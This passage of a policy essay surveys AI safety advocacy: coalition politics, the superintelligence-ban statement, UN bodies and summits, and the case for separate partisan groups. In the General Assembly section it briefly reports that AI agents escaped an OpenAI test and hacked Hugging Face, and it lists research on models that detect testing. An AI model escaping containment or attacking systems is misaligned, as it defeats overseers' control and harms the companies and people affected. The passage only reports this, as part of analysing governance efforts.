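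A PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was for journalists and the public, that numbers had gone up, and that diluting the message had done little harm. Still, although the groups kept separate brands, the crowd heard their messages together in a single programme of speeches. The organisers could agree in advance how many speakers each group gets and ask every speaker to finish on the shared demand. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global organisation, came close to this when he told the marchers that they disagreed about a great deal but had all concluded "slow down".

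### A statement from left and right

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public clearly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Prince Harry.

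*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some supporters' reasons for the proposal. Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising.

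A statement like this can make an opinion respectable. A Republican who shares Bannon's politics, or a Democrat who shares Rice's, can now oppose superintelligence without seeming eccentric. Such a statement puts much less pressure on companies, since the signers don't commit to any action if companies ignore them. The institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to AI training, and Silicon Valley did not comply, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

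The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, a strong result on its own. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's Max Tegmark described this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that counts everyone who wanted any regulation, or had no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

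### When allies mean different things

The best-known warning about alliances of this kind is a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Critch asked roughly thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". They described at least a dozen different things, from introspection to the feeling of being awake, and more than 80% seemed surprised to hear the other answers. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

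Critch calls an alliance "conflationary" when its members unite around a word they understand differently. For example, people who mean different things by "consciousness" can all agree that it deserves protection as long as they leave it undefined. The alliance grows because of this confusion, and its members resist defining the word because a definition would split them into factions. Critch suggested that "safety" and "alignment" might also be such words, but did not argue for this.

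Members of a coalition may also understand "superintelligence" differently. Hardin's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Gordon-Levitt says technology companies use the word to mean AI that hooks people and sells advertising. A company could satisfy Gordon-Levitt by dropping its advertising and companion chatbots and still build what Russell fears. The disagreement between Moore and Russell is less troublesome, because they could agree on what to prohibit and put off arguing over whether to ever lift the prohibition until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

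The best reply to Critch is that people can want the same thing for different reasons without being confused. A parent and a security researcher can both want independent audits, and both could tell whether a bill required them. Organisers can check for confusion much as Critch did, by asking each member separately which laws would meet the demand. If the answers differ, it is better to find out before the coalition has a bill to defend. The September letter would probably do well on this test, because "binding" and "independent", though open to argument, are much less so than "safe".

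### Demands that need to change

Anton Leicht accepts that the public wants AI regulated, but in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* he opposes building a popular movement to demand it. He argues that useful policy depends on details that keep changing, such as how close Chinese models are or how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would by now be defending an unworkable demand. Experts can drop such a proposal quickly, but thousands of volunteers who have marched for it may see the change as betrayal.

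He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one demand but could not then move them to another issue. AI safety also lacks a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. A politician can therefore satisfy a vague public wish for regulation with a law that does little for safety.

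A coalition can avoid some of this by demanding a process instead of a number. The September letter calls for government standards without saying what they should be, so regulators could revise a threshold while the coalition's demand stayed the same. But the hardest argument then moves to a regulator, where companies have more staff and expertise than a consumer group. The letter cites that summer's AI incidents as its reason for urgency, and reports of serious incidents might become a rough equivalent of road deaths. However, an increase in reports could simply reflect better reporting.

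PauseAI UK sees a fixed demand as an advantage. Miller writes that having it in the group's name protects against the temptation to water it down for short-term gains. Leicht's worry and Miller's conflict, since a demand that is easy to update is also easy to dilute. A group can be rigid about the goal of a pause and flexible about the treaty terms, but this works only while a pause remains the right goal. PauseAI UK largely takes this approach by leaving the detailed drafting to others.

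### What might get traded away

Leicht also fears that a popular movement would neglect catastrophic risk. Labour rights, the environment and hostility to big technology companies are easier to campaign on, and the people who join for those reasons could set the agenda. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm the safety groups, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

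Suppose senators offered strict rules for children's chatbots in return for overriding state laws on frontier AI. A children's group could accept, declare victory and leave the coalition. The safety groups would then have worked for a law that made their own position worse, even though nobody in the coalition had acted in bad faith.

Transformer replies to Leicht that advocates focused on catastrophic risk have little to lose by joining a broad coalition. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, catastrophic risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic, so legislators feel little pressure to address it unless advocates pair it with a more popular concern. This argument is convincing about Congress but less so about officials, who have sometimes acted on expert warnings without any public pressure, as Sunak and Biden did in 2023.

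Safety groups can also protect themselves by choosing demands that their allies could not drop without hurting themselves. The letter's defence of state laws is a good example, because children's groups and consumer groups have their own state laws to protect, and an offer to override all state laws would threaten every group. The signers call their demands a minimum, but the letter doesn't stop any of them from endorsing a weaker bill. A private promise to consult the others before endorsing anything would help, and would be easy to make for any member not already planning to leave.

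### Sharing a reputation

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said that he had no role in the organisation, that he had attended none of its events, and that moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. Stop AI wrote that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the same day.

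The attack caused problems for peaceful activists too. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had to answer questions about it on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without any call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. PauseAI argues that organised movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint. A single case can't show which effect is larger, but both give groups reason to moderate their forums and offer newcomers something lawful to do.

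Some groups had already enforced limits. Elmore expelled the two founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories, language he said he regretted. A coalition needs to agree on such rules in advance, because its opponents will not wait while it debates them.

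Leicht expects opponents to blame every safety group for a movement's worst moments. He concedes that research on protest suggests radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees them as clearly separate. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. AI groups are harder to tell apart because they share funders. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also signed the September letter.

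Leicht also warned that officials would dismiss public support if safety funders appeared to have manufactured it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks the opposition to the ban carried weight because it looked spontaneous. Humans First has since faced the accusation he predicted. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets have disavowed the group and that critics call it a fake grassroots group with ties to the left. Kremer says it has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the safety funder whom critics connect to it. Established organisations are less exposed to this charge, because nobody can plausibly claim that AI safety donors created Consumer Reports or a teachers' union. Consumer Reports also signed a letter with PauseAI's largest funder five months after the attack, so the association did not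 deter this cautious mainstream group.

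## The case for multilateral processes

When a model's weights are available for anyone to download, people in other countries can copy it and remove its safeguards. Every government then has to deal with the misuse, including those that had no say in the release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore treat the misuse of such models as a shared international concern. National laws cover it poorly because the developer, the person misusing the model and the victims may all be in different countries.

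Countries also find it hard to slow AI development alone. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself because competitors would carry on, and a government that slowed its own companies would likewise worry about foreign ones. A letter on slowing AI development, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, raised the need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Doing this for both American and Chinese companies would take an agreement between states.

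States left out of making the rules have little reason to follow them. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If only those two countries wrote the rules, other governments could buy from whichever side asked less of them, or invite companies to build data centres where the rules did not apply. Rival groups are already forming. By July 2026, Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. With a process open to every state, other countries would not have to choose between the two sides.

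### Working without a vote

Advocacy groups have no vote in diplomacy, but they can make themselves useful to the people who do.

Advocates can try to influence a multilateral process by writing text before diplomats need it. While a UN advisory body was preparing its 2024 report on AI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, sent it a plan that proposed an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. The body recommended a scientific panel, and the UN created one in 2025. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), who work for the non-profit, write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the plan informed the report's recommendations. It may have, but Canada and France had proposed a similar panel in 2018, so the UN could well have created one without the plan.

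The window for this kind of work can be short. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), officials consulted outside groups about the new bodies on 18 February 2025, the day before their second consultation with member states. The paper came out ten days later, so a group that arrived without proposed wording had little time to draft it.

Groups can also supply experts. The UN recruited the members of its panel through an open call, and the panel may consult outsiders informally. But members serve in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest, so no organisation can send a delegate.

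Small delegations probably need the most help. A large country can send an AI specialist to a meeting, while a diplomat from a small one may be covering trade and fisheries in the same week. Both countries have one vote in the General Assembly. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An outside group that briefs a small mission can gain a lot of power over what the country says, which is a good reason to disclose who funds the briefing.

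Some groups bring governments together themselves. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. Ministers at the forum called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November.

Publicity is harder to use, because an advocacy group can expose a country for blocking an agreement only if one has been proposed, and AI diplomacy has so far produced few proposed agreements. Groups can still compare what governments say. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three international lawyers for EJIL: Talk!, compared governments' statements at the Global Dialogue. It found no reference to human rights from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy grounded in human rights law. Any advocacy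 group could publish a similar comparison about safety.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Safety advocates had helped to put catastrophic risk on Rishi Sunak's agenda, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that risk. More than 100 organisations, some of them trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

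In Seoul the following May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The summits then moved away from safety. The Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title, but the Paris summit in February 2025 used "action" and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 used "impact". The United States and Britain also refused to sign the final statement in Paris. Each host sets its own agenda, so advocates who had spent months persuading British officials had to begin again with Korean, French and Indian ones.

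Some groups used the New Delhi summit to prepare for the UN process. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes submissions that the initiative and its partners made to the UN process during and after the summit. The initiative's members include technology companies and human rights groups. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

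The most useful product of the Bletchley summit is probably the International AI Safety Report. Governments there asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the safety researchers who helped write it contributed expertise rather than demands.

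The report may have had more influence on law than any summit declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a private meeting of AI policy specialists in July 2026, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw partly on the report, and the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, it has shaped legislation in both leading AI powers without a treaty. The speakers were anonymous, though, and a government can borrow a report's categories without adopting strict rules.

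### Scientists from rival states

Scientists can meet when their governments are barely talking. In 2023, non-profits began the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good". Individuals signed these statements, and no government had to act on them.

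Singapore has since used similar meetings to produce something closer to a shared research plan. Its government convened scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, came from a steering committee that included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI in Beijing and two scientists from Tsinghua University. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did people from ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety, which both campaign for stricter rules. Four months before the MisAnthropic Statement, the center's Dan Hendrycks was listed as a contributor, as were two Anthropic employees.

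The contributors agreed on what researchers should work on. Their priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested;
- clear red lines for AI behaviour that undermines human control;
- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI;
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them.

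Bengio and colleagues describe the result as "not a policy document". They argue that rivals can share much of this research "at little to no competitive cost". That explains why the rivals could agree, but it makes their agreement weak evidence that the same countries would accept limits on their companies. Bengio and colleagues also concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Better research will do little to prevent such incidents unless someone makes companies use it. The meetings may matter more in an emergency, because a researcher in Beijing who has spent two years drafting text with colleagues in California will know whom to call.

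### Red lines with a deadline

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. More than 70 organisations also backed it. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* outlines the campaign's proposed path: countries would draft the red lines, scientists would publish standards for verifying them, global forums would endorse them, and a binding treaty would come later.

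With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is no such agreement, though the campaign helped make the term familiar to diplomats. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* summarises a July meeting of advocates and officials in Geneva, where one group suggested starting with a ban that nobody would oppose, such as one on child sexual exploitation material, and finding signatories within a year. Such a ban would not address the engineered pandemics that worried the original signers, but a first agreement on any subject would establish how countries sign up and who checks their compliance.

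### What the Geneva Dialogue could decide

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus in August 2025, created two bodies and limited both to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country or employer. It publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments and other groups meet for up to two days a year in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss that report and wider questions.

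The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, could not adopt a rule, standard or joint declaration. The United Nations' *FAQ* calls it "not a negotiating forum" and says this was deliberate, so that all countries could speak on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation. The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who gave their own view of where countries were converging. They listed four points, all of which a government could endorse without limiting what its companies build: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries in access to AI, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation.

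Every member state could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Organisations needed accreditation, and the UN did not admit people representing only themselves, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. By the UN's count, more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Each of the four themed discussions had one co-chair from a government and one from outside. Some civil society speakers got prominent slots, including Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of internet rights groups, who addressed the plenary on the second day. His main message to governments was that AI's development is not inevitable and that they should learn from the history of internet governance (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance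 2026*). Others had to improvise to get speaking time. The speaking notes for a March consultation begin by thanking a University of Sheffield academic for sharing a slot (Davies, 2026, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

In the consultations, governments were the only kind of participant whose top priority was getting help to build their own AI capacity. Most of the others put safety first. An AI safety group will therefore find plenty of agreement among fellow campaigners in Geneva but much less among the states it needs to persuade. Training officials to test AI models would serve both aims, so it might be a good place to start.

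The scientific panel gave safety more attention. Its preliminary report, published days before the Dialogue, warned that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility with governments that disagree about what to do, but leaves advocates to make the recommendations.

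### The General Assembly in September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Both figures are from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On Monday 21 September, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". It described how AI agents had escaped an OpenAI test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said the United States would encourage AI instead of restraining it, according to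 Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

On Wednesday, at France's request, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio and three chief executives briefed the council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

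The companies whose conduct was under discussion were heard directly, while the Future of Life Institute replied by press release the next day. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the speeches but asked every country to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that would not comply from its market. Most countries could not enforce a halt in California, but they could all refuse to let a product in. Losing access to twenty countries at once would matter to OpenAI, even if losing Norway alone might not.

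A week after Trump's speech, on 29 September, Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* announced a much more ambitious demand. The joint statement calls on governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately and to begin negotiating a binding agreement. It asks companies to stop and investors to withhold their money. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from a Nigerian press freedom group that signed, gives the text. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

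- independent assessors certify models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down;
- companies disclose their safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents;
- companies check for human rights and environmental harms throughout their supply chains, and they and their executives are liable for them;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement;
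- governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The signers work on labour, racial justice, the environment and digital rights, so the call brought the demand for a halt to groups that had mostly not joined earlier calls. They mention extinction in one sentence and give more space to fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. But they define frontier AI as models that could cause "severe or widespread harm" without setting a threshold, so governments would have to argue over which models the definition covered. The conditions also cover much more than loss of control. A model that its developer had proved safe would still be banned if the company had not finished checking its suppliers. Campaigners for red lines ask states to forbid a few things and permit the rest, which is much easier for a government to accept.

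### Slow, voluntary and unwelcome in Washington

None of these bodies can compel a company to do anything. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, called the UN's new bodies a "symbolic triumph" that looked "mostly powerless", in remarks quoted by Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. People who work with the UN mostly accept that the bodies have little power. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. Dad thinks the UN can still stop the rest of the world from becoming "the track that the AI race is run on".

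Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that the UN should take on only what countries cannot do well alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Incident reporting looks like the best prospect for an early agreement. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked the Security Council for better incident reporting, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China. With a shared reporting system, governments would learn about an escape like July's without relying on the developer to tell them, though the system would not stop a dangerous model.

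At the July meeting in Geneva, participants pointed to the Financial Action Task Force as a model for a stronger body. The task force sets standards against money laundering without a treaty, and foreign banks become wary of countries on its blacklist. An AI body could work similarly if cloud providers and chip makers took its lists seriously, though most of the important companies are American.

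The UN is also slow. It convened its advisory body in 2023 and held the first Dialogue almost three years later. Oweke expects no significant change soon, because countries cannot review the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue until 2027 or 2028. But he notes that any member state can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, and that smaller coalitions can move first, as France, Spain and the UN children's agency did on child safety. The scientific panel works to a yearly schedule, but it published its account of the Hugging Face attack about two months later.

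Consensus slows the process further. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the openness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. A campaign for strict limits on frontier models has to expect a weaker text from 193 countries than from 22.

American resistance is the most serious obstacle. The United States let the founding resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, but in the Security Council that September, the day before the Dialogue's launch, it opposed all multilateral AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva to speak about growth and adoption. In September 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council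 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Oweke calls winning over Washington and its allies "an extremely uphill task", but points out that the United States proposed the UN's first resolution on AI, in 2024, so its position has changed before. Other states could go ahead without the United States, as they did in banning landmines and nuclear weapons.

Civil society groups complain that the UN invites them without listening to them. Some told the Global Network Initiative's July meeting that they had had no chance to engage, and described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". They could not tell how organisers chose speakers or used the more than 1,500 written submissions. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, told the same meeting that civil society's involvement "is not an accessory, it is essential", but admitted that indigenous peoples, environmental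 groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Her Estonian colleague, Rein Tammsaar, pointed to efforts to pay for travel and urged the groups to keep building evidence so that the second round would focus more on practical results.

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. For the first time, the process will produce a text that a country can weaken or refuse, and that outside groups can compare with their submissions. These groups may not get another chance, because the General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after the New York meeting.

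## The case for many separate groups with different allies

A single organisation has to choose among potential allies. A Republican senator is unlikely to trust a group that spent the last election attacking Republicans, and a Chinese diplomat is unlikely to trust one that lobbies for an American lead. The field as a whole can avoid this choice if different groups work with different allies.

Anton Leicht makes the fullest case for this approach in *The Flood*, written soon after New York's June 2026 primary. At the time, many AI company employees who care about safety expected to become rich as their employers went public, but Washington had only a handful of organisations ready to take their money. Leicht recommends building a portfolio of groups whose fortunes do not rise and fall together.

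### One cluster is an easy target

If a few organisations with similar donors, style and politics make up most of "AI safety", an opponent can describe them all in one sentence and raise money against them. Leicht thinks this is cheap, because an opponent can defeat an attempt to buy influence with a fraction of the money behind it by drawing enough attention to it. In *The devil you know*, he notes that David Sacks kept attacking effective altruists, although safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology of the tech right's adversaries. He attributes some of these attacks to feuds within Silicon Valley and to the movement's own mistakes, so the similarity of the groups is only part of the explanation.

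Each political camp also needs messengers it trusts. An unorthodox Republican might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A pro-technology moderate might accept a narrow rule for frontier models while avoiding the usual pro-regulation groups, and a left-wing populist would refuse to meet anyone with ties to an AI company. A bill that needs 60 Senate votes must win support from several of these camps, and each legislator has to be able to explain their support to constituents.

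Two large networks that compete to look powerful will also tend to spend in the same districts. When one endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to defeat that candidate, to keep an opponent out of Congress and to make its rival's spending look useless. Much of the spending then cancels out, as in the Bores race. Leicht says such fights have led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI.

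He expects more varied groups to provoke fewer of these contests. This is less certain than the rest of his argument, because Leading the Future could attack any candidate who supports strict rules, whoever paid for the campaign.

Nobody knows which safety rules would work best, so a field that unites behind one agenda could get it through Congress and still fail to make AI safer. Leicht would rather see safety groups fight each other than have "a strong consensus on weakly-held beliefs".

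*Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* made some of this case in early 2025. An openly Republican group gets a say in the party's platform, and its staff can win appointments that would never go to people from a bipartisan group. Separate groups can also take bigger risks. A group that had courted Trump's movement in 2023 would have looked foolish if Trump had lost, but it would have been very useful after he won. By contrast, when the campaign for SB 1047 failed, most safety organisations suffered because outsiders saw them as one movement.

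Leicht insists that the differences between groups must be real, and that groups should sometimes publicly oppose each other's bills. One reader replied that pretending would be easier, since a small group could present itself as highly conservative while its staff stayed friends with people on the other side. Critics already accuse safety groups of doing roughly this, and a single leaked message could discredit the honest conservative groups along with the fake one.

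### Neutral experts

In an older approach, scientists have no political ally. They agree on a minimum of established facts and advise whoever is in power, much as the UN's climate panel does, so they don't lose an ally when a party loses an election. In 2023 this approach helped to produce Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit.

Leicht thinks it no longer works alone, because politicians feel less need for experts than they did then and no longer see them as neutral. Advice also gives politicians little reason to put AI ahead of other priorities. He names three things that could:

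- voters who rank the issue highly;
- a place in the platform of a party that will eventually govern;
- a proposal cheap enough for both parties to pass quietly.

Expert testimony alone supplies none of these, and many safety proposals are politically difficult. A reader of the essay cited the American debate over the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests as a warning. Scientists used their expertise to argue for a ban, and equally qualified scientists then questioned whether it was feasible or worthwhile. The dispute damaged the image of scientists as objective.

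Leicht still wants neutral experts, but in organisations that only provide expertise. Many safety groups combine expert statements, policy research, lobbying and public campaigns, so an official who dislikes a group's campaign can dismiss its research. The UN's scientific panel avoids this by making no recommendations. But its members can still take public positions elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which critics could cite as evidence that the panel is biased.

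### A worked example

Suppose two parties each govern half the time, and two groups want the same safety rule. One group allies itself with one party, and the other allies itself with neither. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Tied group | Untied group |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the rule when the ally governs | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Passes the rule when the other party governs | 0.05 | 0.20 |
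| Passes the rule overall | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| The law survives the next term | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The rule passes and lasts | 0.169 | 0.19 |

The tied group's overall chance of passing a law is the average of its chances under the two parties, 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. It does better if the only aim is to pass the law. But the other party is more likely to repeal a law it had no part in, so the tied group does worse once each group's chance of passing a law is multiplied by the chance that the law survives.

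This result depends on the gap in survival, since the tied group would stay ahead if both laws were equally durable. With the other numbers unchanged, it stays ahead as long as its law has more than about an 84% chance of surviving, because 0.225 × 0.844 is 0.19. Leicht writes that parties find it very difficult to roll back as much as they pass, except on extraordinarily politicised subjects, which is a reason to think 75% is too low. The survival of the Affordable Care Act supports his view, but the cuts to the 2022 climate law's tax credits suggest that a one-party law can be fragile. Survival also matters less to someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a single term, so that person has more reason to choose the tied group.

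This compares single groups, but a portfolio contains several. Suppose two groups tie themselves to different parties and succeed or fail independently. One of them always has an ally in power, so the probability that at least one rule passes is 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.43. For two untied groups, it is 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.36. But the tied pair has no advantage in passing a law that lasts, with a probability of 0.33 compared with 0.34 for the untied pair. The tied pair's probability would rise to 0.41 if the group allied with the other party defended the law well enough to make it as durable as an untied group's. Much of the benefit of having partisan groups on both sides therefore depends on whether they will protect laws that their own party opposed.

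### Contradictions, weak demands and shared donors

Separate groups will contradict one another. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. These goals conflict because a legal halt would also stop the responsible developers. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over leadership from effective altruists because their movement has grown too close to the AI companies. Gage finds another split between Public First, which fears the technology itself, and the populists, who think the problem is who controls it.

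Some disagreement between groups does little harm. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the debate, already presented it as many competing voices rather than two sides. Leicht thinks open disagreement makes the field look less like a coordinated influence campaign. Disagreement does more harm when groups give opposite advice on the same bill, because a senator who would rather do nothing can quote whichever group opposes the bill.

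Opponents can also choose among the groups' demands. If one group wants licences for frontier models, another wants independent audits and a third only wants companies to publish reports, a company will offer to publish reports and announce that it has satisfied AI safety advocates. If it wants to run an attack ad, it will pick the most extreme demand. Leicht sees an advantage in having a choice of groups, and regretted that prominent safety groups had rejected the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that combined stronger safety rules with preemption. He wants politicians who will accept hard trade-offs to find some safety group willing to support them. Critics of the draft could reply that such a group would make it easier for the industry to win preemption with few concessions. The groups could agree on a minimum that none of them will go below, but they would have to coordinate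 to do so.

Shared donors make it harder to believe that the groups are separate. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was still the only disclosed donor to Public First Action. A conservative might reasonably have asked how independent the group's Republican super PAC was. Transformer found the secrecy about other donors especially striking because the main backers of Leading the Future were known.

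In September, after a widely read resignation statement, accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) traces many of these accusations to industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI unregulated, but accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

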